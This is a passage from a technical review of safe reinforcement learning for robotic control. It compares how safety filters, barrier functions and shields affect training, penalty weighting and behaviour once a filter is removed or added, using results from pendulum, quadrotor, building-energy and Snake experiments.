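Kushwaha and Biron report that a cart balancing a pole within 0.2 metres of the centre had no violations in three runs and the same return as SAC without a filter, which broke the limit on 23% of steps. When the cart had to follow a moving reference, the filter changed only about 0.02% of the actions, which they interpret as a sign that the policy had internalised the constraint. Two of their numbers make this interpretation doubtful. The barrier measures the distance to a position limit, so it cannot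 exceed 0.4 while the cart is inside the permitted range, but they report minimum values of 1.94 and 1.81. The balancing policy also had the same average cost as unfiltered SAC, 9.6. The filter may have enforced a much looser limit than the stated one, and a policy can stay within a loose limit without learning anything from the penalty.

### Does a penalty make the policy timid?

Markgraf and colleagues point out that a reward penalty changes the goal of training. A policy might accept a lower return to avoid corrections, for example by staying far from every obstacle.

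In principle, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return for any positive $w$. The best policy for the task without a penalty can be changed to propose the filter's outputs itself, which leaves its return unchanged and incurs no penalty. No policy can do better in the penalised task, because the penalty only subtracts from the return. A policy that achieves this return therefore does not trigger the filter along its path.

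This argument assumes that the policy can follow the limit exactly, which a noisy policy cannot do. Suppose the return at the wall rises by 3 per unit of speed, up to a speed of 0.2, and the policy draws its speed from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best mean speed is then about 0.41 for $w = 1$, 0.19 for $w = 10$ and $-0.025$ for $w = 100$. With the largest weight, the robot backs away from the wall on average, because only such a low mean keeps most of the random speeds below the limit. If the noise shrinks during training, the mean can return to the limit.

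A large penalty can also stop the policy from exploring before it has learned the task. Pham and colleagues observed this when they trained a simulated arm, without a filter, to reach a target near an obstacle. The arm never learned to avoid the obstacle with a penalty of 20 per collision, and with 1,000 it stayed near its starting position instead of reaching for the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar returns, but the larger one halved the number of collisions.

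The argument fails completely if no available action satisfies the constraint, because the penalty then cannot reach zero. This probably happened when Kushwaha and Biron applied their method to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The return fell by 70% compared with unfiltered SAC. The limit itself explains part of the loss, since the task rewards speed, but Kushwaha and Biron also attribute some of it to the penalty, which discouraged fast actions even where the filter hardly changed them. Their filter adds a margin for model errors, which was 1.782 on this task. At constant speed, its condition holds only if the robot stays 1.98 below the speed limit. When the motors cannot slow the robot that much in one step, the filter's slack variable allows the shortfall. The penalty has no slack variable, so it keeps training the policy to move more slowly.

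A penalty can also teach the policy to be as conservative as the filter. While the filter is running, this doesn't slow the robot any further, because the filter would slow it anyway. If the designer later removes the filter, the robot still brakes as early as the filter's gain required, even where braking later would be safe.

### Choosing the weight

The right weight depends on the units of the reward and the action. Dividing each action component by its permitted range keeps components with large numerical values from dominating the penalty. A reasonable starting point is to choose $w$ so that the penalty's gradient, $2wc$ for a typical correction $c$, is about as large as the critic's. At the wall, the critic's sideways gradient is 1 and the correction is 0.8, so $w$ would be about 0.6.

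If the training signal keeps pushing proposed actions outwards beyond the boundary, as in imitation learning or with a straight-through gradient, the penalty weight $w$ also determines how much correction remains. An outward push of strength $g$ balances the penalty at a correction of $g/(2w)$. To keep the correction at or below 0.05 when $g = 3$, $w$ must be at least 30. When the return is flat beyond the boundary, even a small weight brings the proposed actions back to it, but more slowly.

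Markgraf and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 for their penalty critic, and no single value suited every task. On the pendulum and in building control, all four gave stable training and fewer interventions. The quadrotor needed the larger weights. In navigation, where the best route runs along the obstacles, training converged best with a small weight. This suggests testing weights over at least a factor of ten and starting low when the task rewards working close to the limit. Recording the unpenalised return and the size of the corrections separately makes it easier to compare runs, since the penalised return changes with $w$ even if the policy's behaviour does not.

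## Measured results of the two training setups in control tasks

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether the filter's gradient helps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) argued that it does. They trained SAC with a CBF-QP that leaves a margin for disturbances estimated from data during training. Near an unsafe state, a filter's correction can change abruptly. An algorithm that treats the filter as part of the environment has to learn these jumps from experience, which they expected to slow learning. They therefore trained the critic on executed actions, passed its gradient back through the quadratic program, and reported better learning. Their full method also generated extra training data from a learned model of the robot, so its overall gain does not isolate the gradient's effect.

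Two years later, *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) found no such advantage. It compared several ways of enforcing action constraints on simulated robots, using SAC and TD3 (twin-delayed DDPG, a more stable version). The simplest method, which put the filter in the environment and trained the critic on proposals, performed about as well as the specialised algorithms. Differentiable optimisation layers did not beat it and could be slow to run.

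Markgraf and colleagues point out that this benchmark used static constraints. In their own experiments, the safe action set changes with the state, as it does for a robot near a wall.

### Four tasks and two algorithms

In the first task, a motor has to hold a pendulum upright. In the second, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point using two thrusts. In the third, the navigation task, a point robot has to reach a goal among three obstacles, at least one of which always stands between start and goal. In the fourth, the policy controls a building's battery and heat pump to keep the electricity bill low and the rooms near a chosen temperature. The filter keeps the rooms between 18 and 24 °C and the battery within its capacity.

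The filter for the pendulum and the quadrotor permits an action only if every possible next state lies in a region where some controller can keep the system forever. The goals of staying safe and completing the task are largely compatible in these two balancing tasks but conflict in navigation.

Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3, which differentiates a critic, and A2C, which weights log-probabilities. They tuned each algorithm without a filter and kept those settings for all filtered runs. They trained each variant seven times and evaluated the runs on ten random seeds. They tested each remedy for action aliasing with the same four weights, from 0.1 to 2.

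All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The highest intervention counts suggest that an episode lasts 200 steps in the balancing tasks, 100 in the navigation task and 23 in the building task.

### Results without a penalty

The table gives the average return, with the number of interventions per episode in parentheses.

| Task | TD3, filter in the environment | TD3, filter in the policy | A2C, either setup |
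|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −10.5 (4.1) | −177.1 (170) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −66.3 (200) | −66.1 (200) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −51.3 (82) | −19.5 (57) |
| Building energy | −16.1 (17) | −26.5 (23) | −14.1 (17) |

With TD3, putting the filter in the environment gave higher returns on every task except the pendulum, where the two setups were close. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged, which lowered that setup's averages. Kasaura and colleagues' finding therefore also holds when the constraints depend on the state, at least for TD3 without a penalty. With A2C, the two setups gave identical results, as the theory predicts.

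On the quadrotor, the filter corrected both TD3 policies on nearly every step, although hovering is safe. The policies had settled on actions outside the safe set and relied on the filter to correct them. The higher return of the environment setup (−49 against −66) is therefore not a measure of how safe its proposed actions were.

On the pendulum task, TD3 needed almost no corrections with the filter in the environment, but A2C with the same filter setup needed 170 per episode and scored −177. So neither the task nor the setup explains TD3's good result by itself.

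The choice of algorithm sometimes mattered more than the setup. On navigation, A2C without any remedy had a better average return than every TD3 variant, including those with penalties. Returns on this task varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of about 20, so small differences in average return mean little.

### Results with a penalty

For TD3, the next table shows each remedy's best return over the four weights, again with interventions in parentheses.

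| Task | Environment: reward penalty | Policy: distance loss | Policy: penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −13.2 (0.03) | −8.1 (1.3) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −42.8 (46) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −32.7 (80) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Building energy | −18.7 (3) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

With the filter in the policy, both remedies raised the return on all four tasks and largely fixed the convergence problems. In Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the environment setup with a penalty. The comparison favours the policy setup somewhat, because it had two remedies and eight configurations to choose from, while the environment setup had one remedy and four configurations. On the pendulum and in the building, the environment setup also did better without the penalty, with returns of −11.5 and −16.1. The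 policy setup still does better on those two tasks, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

On the quadrotor, the best returns are nearly equal, but the policies differ considerably in how often the filter intervenes. A reward penalty of weight 2 cut interventions from 194 to 46, while the penalty critic at the same weight left 135. A designer who plans to keep the filter could accept either policy. The distance loss improved the return from −66 to −49 but left 193 interventions, as expected from a loss that stops at the boundary.

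In the navigation task, the distance loss worked better than the reward penalty. It roughly halved the interventions at every weight, and the return stayed between −26 and −29. The reward penalty did harm at the larger weights. As its weight increased from 0.1 to 2, the return fell from −34 to −48 and the interventions rose from 86 to 97. With A2C and a weight of 1 or 2, the filter intervened on all 100 steps and the return dropped from −19 to −50 or worse.

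The penalty on corrections may have led to more of them because it depends on their squared size, while the count ignores size. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle and keeps attempting actions slightly beyond the limit incurs almost no penalty but triggers the filter on every step. This would also explain the poor returns, though confirming it would require the sizes of the corrections.

The penalty weight can matter a lot. On the pendulum, a reward penalty of weight 2 lowered TD3's return in the environment setup from −11.5 to −45.5, even though there were no corrections to remove. The difference in units may explain the drop. The torque ranges from −8 to 8, so a correction of 4 during early exploration would reduce the reward by 32 in a single step, while the pendulum's angle never reduces it by more than about 10. The policy may have learned to avoid corrections before it learned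 to balance well.

A2C did poorly on the pendulum, with a return of −177. Reward penalties with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 raised the return to −33 and −25, but weights of 1 and 2 raised it only to −114 and −156. The distance loss was clearly better, giving −7 to −8 at all four weights. Markgraf and colleagues still conclude that penalties usually work better than this loss for A2C. That holds on the quadrotor, where the best run with a penalty scored −50 with 64 interventions and the best run with the distance loss scored −59 with 198.

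### The fewest corrections and the best return

The building task separates two aims that designers often treat as one. These are the TD3 results for each weight:

| Weight | Environment: reward penalty | Policy: penalty critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.1 (17) | −26.5 (23) |
| 0.1 | −18.7 (3.1) | −14.6 (14) |
| 0.5 | −20.0 (0.4) | −12.7 (15) |
| 1 | −23.1 (0) | −14.4 (11) |
| 2 | −20.9 (0) | −12.6 (12) |

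In the environment setup, a penalty weight of 1 or 2 eliminated interventions but gave a worse return than no penalty. With the penalty critic, the filter was still active on about half of the steps, but the return was the best in the table. Choosing the controller with the fewest interventions would therefore mean choosing one of the worst performers here. The pattern was milder on the pendulum, where policies trained with a penalty critic triggered the filter 5 to 17 times per episode, compared with 4 without one, but earned better returns.

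A plausible reason for the building result is that saving money requires using the battery's full range. A policy that charges until the battery is full will often command slightly too much charge, and the filter reduces the command without lowering the return. A policy that learned to avoid corrections may stop charging early.

However, a policy can achieve a good return with few interventions on this task, although TD3 with a reward penalty did not find one that does. A2C with a reward penalty of weight 2 needed only 2.2 interventions and scored −13.4, slightly better than the −14.1 it scored without a penalty. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a correction penalty need not lower the best achievable return.

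The published A2C figures for this task may not be fully reliable. The distance loss results match TD3's digit for digit, evidently because of a copying error. The reward penalty and the penalty critic should give identical results for A2C, as they do on the other three tasks, but here they differ (2.2 interventions against none at weight 2). Their returns are almost the same, so the point about A2C still holds.

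### What the gradient costs in computing time

Markgraf and colleagues timed 10,000 training steps of TD3 on one processor, using cvxpylayers for the filter in the policy. Training with the filter in the policy rather than in the environment took 3.6 to 3.7 times as long on the navigation task, 5.5 to 6.0 times on the pendulum, 9.0 to 12.0 times on the quadrotor and 12.3 to 12.5 times on the building task. The reward penalty in the environment setup did not measurably increase training time.

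The difficulty of the projection explains much of the variation. In navigation, the program only has to find the closest point in a given set of actions. In the other tasks, it must ensure that every possible next state is in the safe region, which adds many auxiliary variables to the optimisation problem even though the action has only one or two components.

The number of projections also affects training time. A filter in the environment requires one projection per system step, while a filter in the policy adds a batch of projections to every critic or policy update. Emam and colleagues note this extra computation, but add that the deployed controller is no slower because it still solves one problem per step. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the derivative computations in cvxpylayers and expect newer solvers to reduce it. Faster solvers would not reduce the number of projections.

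### Differentiable simulators

In the experiments so far, a critic had to stand in for the unknown effect of an action on later rewards. A differentiable simulator can compute that effect directly. For the reward of a single step, with $x'$ the next state, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial u} = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial \tilde u} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial x'}\,\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \tilde u}\right)\frac{\partial \tilde u}{\partial u}$$

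The last factor is the filter's Jacobian. The filter sits between the policy and the simulator, so the gradient reaches the policy through the filter's Jacobian unless the designer replaces that Jacobian with something else.

In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) trained policies this way with SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic), which differentiates through a short stretch of simulation and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after it. For comparison, they trained PPO and SAC with the filter in the environment. The tasks were again a pendulum, a quadrotor and a building, but the reward scales differed from those of Markgraf and colleagues. They ran each variant ten times. They also tested a ray mask, which moves every action towards the centre of the safe action set.

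| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Building energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

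These averages leave out runs that never converged. SHAC did best on the two balancing tasks, but it already led there without a filter, so its advantage comes from the simulator's gradient. On the quadrotor, the projection improved SAC and PPO but made SHAC much worse. SHAC's remaining lead over SAC, −333 against −338, is well within the uncertainty. On the building task, SHAC stayed far behind the best of the other algorithms, which Walter and colleagues attribute to noise in the environment.

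The projection also left two of SHAC's ten pendulum runs stuck. The pendulum has a single action, so every intervention removes the whole gradient. Adding the distance loss reduced the stuck runs to one, the same number as without a filter, and restored quadrotor performance to about the unfiltered level. In the TD3 experiments, a plain gradient through the projection likewise reduced performance, and adding a distance loss reversed most of the drop.

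SAC's collapse on the pendulum, from −14 to −1,083, fits Emam and colleagues' concern about leaving the filter in the environment. The error of SAC's critic kept growing during training. But Walter and colleagues did not train SAC with the filter's gradient, so their results do not show whether the gradient would have prevented the collapse. In Oh and colleagues' driving tasks, SAC learned well in a filtered environment.

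The ray mask keeps a gradient in every direction but also changes safe actions. For example, if the motors allow speeds towards the wall from −1 to 1 and the safe limit is 0.2, the safe speeds run from −1 to 0.2, with their centre at −0.4. On the side facing the wall, the mask multiplies distances from this centre by $0.6/1.4 \approx 0.43$, so a proposal of 1.0 becomes 0.2, and a safe proposal of 0.2 becomes −0.14. The gradient shrinks by the same factor. With SHAC, the ray mask beat the projection on the quadrotor and in the building, and no run got stuck.

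Walter and colleagues also tried the ray mask with a straight-through gradient. This closed the gap to unfiltered training on the quadrotor, where the best action is usually safe, but five of the thirty runs across the three tasks failed to converge. A gentler mask, which barely changes actions near the centre, worked best on the quadrotor when they added the distance loss, and all thirty of its runs converged.

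In their pendulum timings, the projection made SHAC 5.1 times slower than without a filter. PPO and SAC, which do not differentiate the filter, were 4.5 and 4.8 times slower, so differentiating it added little. SHAC differentiates the projections it has just solved in the simulation, whereas TD3 has to solve new ones for its stored states. This suggests that repeated projections cause much of TD3's slowdown.

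Training with the ray mask took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long as training without a filter, because the program first had to approximate the centre of the safe set. Kasaura and colleagues had found similar mappings to be faster than differentiable projection layers, but in their benchmark the centre was either known or computed once and stored. The speed of such a mapping therefore depends on how easy the centre is to find.

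### Filters with hundreds of controls

*End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to groups of up to 100 quadcopters, with 1,200 state variables and 400 controls. One network steers the whole group around obstacles. Training differentiates an objective over complete flights that combines control effort with the final distance to the targets. Each update uses 32 flights of 50 time steps, so it requires solving the CBF-QP at least 1,600 times.

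Their solver repeats a cheap operation $T$ until its result $y$ stops changing, so that $y = T(y, u)$. The exact derivative of this result is

$$\frac{dy}{du} = \left(I - \frac{\partial T}{\partial y}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial T}{\partial u}$$

Computing the inverse requires solving a large linear system at every time step of every flight. Li and colleagues replace the inverse with the identity matrix. This technique, called Jacobian-free backpropagation, amounts to differentiating only the last iteration.

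Working through their operation for one constraint with a normal $a$ of length 1 gives the approximate Jacobian $\zeta\,(I - \tfrac12 aa^\top)$, where $\zeta$ is the solver's step size. In the wall example, with their value of $\zeta = 0.5$, the approximation turns the gradient $(3,\ 1)$ into $(0.75,\ 0.5)$, while the exact derivative gives $(0,\ 1)$. The approximation is the same whether or not the constraint is active, and it lets through part of the gradient towards the wall. In this respect it resembles a straight-through gradient.

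Li and colleagues compared their method with two that compute the gradient more exactly, one by differentiating through all the solver's iterations and the other by using cvxpylayers. In each cell of the table, the first number is the control cost along the way and the second is the cost of missing the targets. Lower values are better.

| Group | States, controls | Approximate gradient | Through all repetitions | cvxpylayers |
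|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 velocity-controlled robots | 150, 150 | 82.3 / 0.75 | 117.7 / 15.0 | 75.9 / 0.13 |
| 1 acceleration-controlled robot | 4, 2 | 0.14 / 0.005 | 0.36 / 1.01 | 0.23 / 0.001 |
| 6 acceleration-controlled robots | 24, 12 | 5.19 / 0.013 | 5.92 / 0.106 | 5.46 / 0.001 |
| 5 quadcopters | 60, 20 | 23.1 / 0.12 | 23.8 / 0.07 | 25.4 / 0.03 (relaxed constraints) |
| 30 quadcopters | 360, 120 | 172 / 0.18 | 174 / 0.89 | Failed |
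| 100 quadcopters | 1,200, 400 | 795 / 1.66 | Failed | Failed |

On the smaller problems, where cvxpylayers worked, its policies ended closer to their targets, usually with somewhat more effort, so exact derivatives were worth using there. On the larger problems, cvxpylayers failed even with slack variables in the constraints. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to nearly singular KKT systems, whose errors grow as the gradient propagates backward through a flight.

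Memory also limited the two alternatives. With 100 quadcopters, both exceeded the 16 GB available on the graphics card, while the approximate method needed 2 GB. For the 50 velocity-controlled robots, however, cvxpylayers used less graphics memory than the approximate method (122 MB against 565 MB), though it needed more than four times as much ordinary memory.

Li and colleagues prove that the approximate gradient still lowers the cost and training approaches a stationary point under certain conditions, including that the normals of all the constraints are linearly independent. The acceleration-controlled robots each have two controls and three obstacles, so their three constraint normals lie in a plane and cannot be linearly independent. The proof therefore does not cover those tasks, although the method worked on them.

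All the methods compared here differentiate the filter in some way. The experiments show that one can train through a very large filter, but they do not test whether a policy trained without its gradient would have done worse. The barrier functions stayed positive on the test flights. The filter still had to intervene near the obstacles, because the control cost counts only executed actions.

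## What happens when the filter is removed or added after training

Markgraf and colleagues counted interventions while the filter was running. These counts give some indication of how a policy would behave without the filter, but only running it without the filter can confirm this. Engineers also often add a filter to a policy trained without one. Whether the filter is removed or added, the policy then runs in a different system from the one it trained in.

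### How to run a filter-off test

A filter-off test runs a trained policy from the same starting states with the filter on and with it off, without further learning. Both runs should use the same random disturbances. The policy should act as it will in deployment, usually by taking the mean of its action distribution, because exploration noise can push a safe proposed action over the limit.

Each pair of runs gives two returns and two violation counts. The returns should exclude any training penalties. Violations should be counted against the real limit rather than the filter's condition, since a cautious filter also corrects harmless actions. The return also depends on what the simulator does after a violation. If a crash ends the episode, the robot loses all later rewards, but if the robot can drive on through the wall, its return may look normal or even improve.

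While the filter is off, the program can still compute the filter's output without executing it. This shows how large the filter's corrections would be in the states the policy reaches by itself, and at which step the filter would first have intervened.

Some of those states may be new to the policy. Suppose the robot at the wall controls its acceleration, and the filter keeps its speed towards the wall below its distance from it. At a distance of 0.2, training has then only covered speeds up to 0.2. Without the filter, the robot could brake slightly late and reach that distance at a speed of 0.3. With a maximum deceleration of 1, it could still brake to a stop within 0.045, but training has not covered this state. A good test therefore adds starting states that the filter would have prevented but from which the robot can still recover, along with pushes and sensor noise.

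The evaluation also needs enough test episodes and training runs. If a policy completes 100 independent episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). Several training runs are necessary because two policies trained with the same settings can differ.

The test should also include a policy trained without the filter. Otherwise, poor results after the filter is removed could just mean that the task is hard to do safely.

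### A drone that could not fly alone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran most of this design on a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor. A PPO policy set the thrust of the four rotors and had to follow a figure-eight for five seconds. It earned up to one point at each of the 250 steps for staying close to the figure-eight, so the maximum return was 250. The permitted box was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so following it exactly would have broken the constraints.

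Their model predictive safety filter plans 20 steps ahead and lets an action through if a safe plan exists after it. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the action that allows a safe plan. They placed the filter in the environment, included a penalty in the reward on the squared size of the filter's correction, and began every training episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. They trained five policies for each penalty weight and tested them from 100 starting states.

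| Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

With the filter on, the four settings score within 12 points of each other, and a designer who saw only those scores would choose a weight of 1. Without the filter, that policy scored 31, and the policy with the smallest weight scored 11, which is the return a drone would earn by staying about 1.2 metres from the reference throughout. The filter had evidently been helping to control the drone. It limited tilt and rotation as well as position, so it may have been keeping the drone stable.

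Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered the score by 3 points with the filter on and raised it by 180 with the filter off. In principle, any positive weight makes safe proposals optimal, but the smaller weights were evidently too weak for PPO to find that optimum.

The average for a weight of 10 is the same in both columns, but the spread is more than three times as large without the filter. The average and spread would look like this if 6% of the flights had scored about 20 and the rest about 223, so an unchanged average doesn't rule out a few complete failures.

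All of the policies violated constraints once the filter was off, including those whose return did not change, although larger weights led to fewer violations. The reward measured only the distance to the reference, which itself left the permitted box, so the return could not reflect the violations.

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies without a filter, some with a fixed penalty for each step in violation, and then added the filter.

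| Violation penalty | Return, filter off | Return, filter on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222.1 | 200.2 | −21.9 |
| 0.01 | 229.0 | 208.3 | −20.7 |
| 0.1 | 222.2 | 210.3 | −11.9 |
| 1 | 206.8 | 199.1 | −7.7 |

Every policy lost return when the filter was added. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because these drones had earned points outside the permitted box. But a policy trained with the filter reached 214.1, so about 14 of the 22 points that the unpenalised policy lost came from training without the filter. The unpenalised policy's commands also showed the chattering that designers complain about, changing more than twice as fast from step to step as those of the policy trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 (16.4 against 7.5).

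A violation penalty closed most of this gap. With a penalty of 0.1, the filtered return was only 4 points below the best, well within the spread between flights, and the commands were smoother than those of the best filter-trained policy. The clearest remaining advantage of training with the filter was fewer violations during training, on 0.22% of steps instead of 67%. The fastest policy trained without a filter needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as the fastest filter-trained policy, but the filter made each step five times slower, so training with it took nearly three times as long in simulation.

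Flights with a real Crazyflie drone gave similar results. Each policy controlled the drone for five flights with the filter on. In each flight, the drone flew a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum return was 375.

| Training | Return | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
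| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over training with no filter and no penalty. The paper also reports up to 1.5% more return than training with the violation penalty, and commands that were 7% less smooth, but these figures come from different policies, and no filter-trained policy beat the penalty baseline on both measures. The policy with the higher return had commands that changed 39% faster, and the one that was only 7% less smooth had a lower return than the baseline.

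Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, found a much larger disadvantage to adding a filter late. They compared agents that learned under a shield with agents that received the same shield only after training, which they call "post-shielding". This differs from the post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues.

In the cruise-control task used by Brorholt and colleagues, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The agent trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, while the agent given the shield only after training had a cost of 11,371 and needed 13.5 interventions per run. The shield often had several safe actions to choose from when it intervened, so the researchers tried other ways of choosing. Picking the action that minimised cost reduced the cost only to 10,768 and raised the number of interventions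 to 17.4. Picking the safe action that the agent itself valued most gave a cost of 11,493, no better than a random choice. The choice of replacement action was therefore a small part of the problem, because the agent had learned a way of driving that did not fit the shield.

That agent was penalized only 10 for violating safety during training, in a task where a run's total cost is in the thousands, so the penalty gave it little incentive to learn limits similar to the shield's. In the drone experiment, too, the policies trained with the largest violation penalties lost the least performance when the filter was added.

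### Shields in a game of Snake

In one case, adding the shield late did no harm. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained deep Q-learning agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. At each crossing, the shield calculates the probability of a collision within the next few moves for every available corridor and blocks the corridors where that probability is above a threshold. The agent chooses among the rest.

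Two of the agents trained with an "informed shield", which also gives the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action. The agent learns about these actions without executing them. The following results are for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks. Each version played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
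| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, blocks above 1% risk | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, blocks above 50% risk | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents played about equally well, including the one that had trained without a shield. That agent probably did as well as the others because a collision loses the game, so it had already learned to avoid collisions. With the shield off, it was clearly the best. The agent trained under the plain shield won 172 fewer games than it did, despite earning higher rewards during training.

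The penalty for blocked actions recovered fewer than half of those wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early to be informative. The shield punishes a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent experiences the crash itself. The penalty is also the same for a 2% risk as for a certain collision, so the agent learns little from it about how dangerous a move is.

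A more cautious agent on another map showed the same pattern. After the shield was removed, the agent trained with the strict informed shield had considerably fewer collisions than the one trained with the plain shield, but more than the one trained without a shield. With the 50% threshold, the penalty hardly helped, presumably because the shield blocked so few actions that the agent was seldom penalized.

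### Fading the filter out, or in

If a policy does badly because it never experiences its own mistakes, one remedy is to let it make some. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this in six grid worlds where the agent observes only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent has to reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot that it can see only when it is close. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a collision or a dead end.

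The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE. In two variants, the shield was on for the first 1,000 episodes. One variant then switched it off at once, while the other kept it active with a probability $p$ that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The violation counts are averages over the six tasks, and an episode can contain at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
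|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

A short calculation shows why fading can work even while the shield is nearly always on. Suppose an unsafe action leads to a crash that costs 100, while the shield's replacement would earn as much as a safe proposal. If the shield is active with probability $p$, the unsafe proposal is worth

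$$100\,(1-p)$$

less than the safe one. With $p = 1$ the difference is zero, which is the action aliasing of earlier sections. With $p = 0.99$ it is already 1, so the return itself now favours the safe proposal. The agent pays for this information with one crash per hundred unsafe proposals, and by the time the shield is mostly off, it makes few of them.

The count during training was low partly because the fading shield still protected the agents. The total of only five violations afterwards is better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid danger themselves. However, they did not avoid it entirely, and the method relies on a reward that punishes violations. In a task like the drone's, where the reward measured only tracking, fading out the shield without adding a penalty would teach the policy little about the limits.

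In the grid worlds of Carr and colleagues, agents trained with a shield were safer than agents that never had one, even when the shield was switched off suddenly. They went on learning for 4,000 episodes after it was removed. In some of these tasks, the shield had also helped them find the goal, which agents without a shield hardly ever reached. In Snake, the agents stopped learning when the shield was removed, and they did worse than agents that never had one.

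Fading out the filter is reasonable in a simulator or where a violation is only inconvenient. On hardware that must not crash, it removes the protection that was the reason for training with the filter.

Adding the filter partway through training makes sense if the filter is poor at first. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) uses a shield that simulates the consequences of an action with a learned model of the environment, and overrides the action if too many of the simulated futures are unsafe. An untrained model might label every state unsafe, and the shield would then stop the agent from exploring and collecting the data that would correct the model. The agent therefore trains without the shield until the model's error in predicting violations stops falling quickly, and the shield is then switched on.

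Under this schedule, the policy makes uncorrected mistakes early on, and each earns a negative reward. This should reduce reliance on the filter as a side effect, but the paper does not compare different schedules.

### Training with a filter in order to drop it

*CBF-RL* is designed to train a policy, using PPO, that can run without a safety filter. During training, the filter is part of the environment and uses the one-constraint formula, while an extra reward term penalises proposed actions that violate the CBF condition or need large corrections. An ablation separates the effect of the filter from that of the reward, using a point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random test environments.

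| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The extra reward made no visible difference with the filter on, but raised the success rate by 54 percentage points with the filter off. The policy trained with only the filter did even worse than the one trained with neither the filter nor the extra reward. The ordinary reward already penalized collisions, but the filter prevented them during training, so the policy could not learn from the penalty.

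The extra reward alone produced almost the whole effect. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is within the sampling error of 1,000 environments. When the experimenters added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, so the filter did contribute something there. It also sped up learning and prevented violations during training. "Internalises" may be too strong a word, because the best policy failed in 7.3% of environments without its filter, compared with 1% with it.

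The same method was used to train a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot slowed down or stepped aside when its operator commanded it to walk into an obstacle. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained without the method caught the robot's feet. These demonstrations included no runs with the filter on for comparison, and they do not separate the effect of the filter from that of the reward. The filter was dropped because it needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state, which is hard to get on a walking robot, whereas a network can learn to act safely from noisy measurements.

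What the robot loses is a proof. With a time step $\Delta t$ and gain $\alpha$, *CBF-RL* shows that a robot whose executed velocity always satisfies the CBF condition obeys

$$h_k \ \ge\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\, h_0 - \frac{\mu}{\alpha\Delta t}$$

after $k$ steps, where $\mu$ bounds the error that comes from moving in discrete steps. For the wall, $h$ is the distance and $\mu = 0$. A robot that starts 0.2 away with a gain of 1 and steps of 0.01 is still at least 0.073 away after 100 steps, whatever the policy proposes. Once the filter is gone, the bound holds only if the network itself satisfies the condition in every state it reaches. A thousand test environments can make this plausible, but they cannot prove it.

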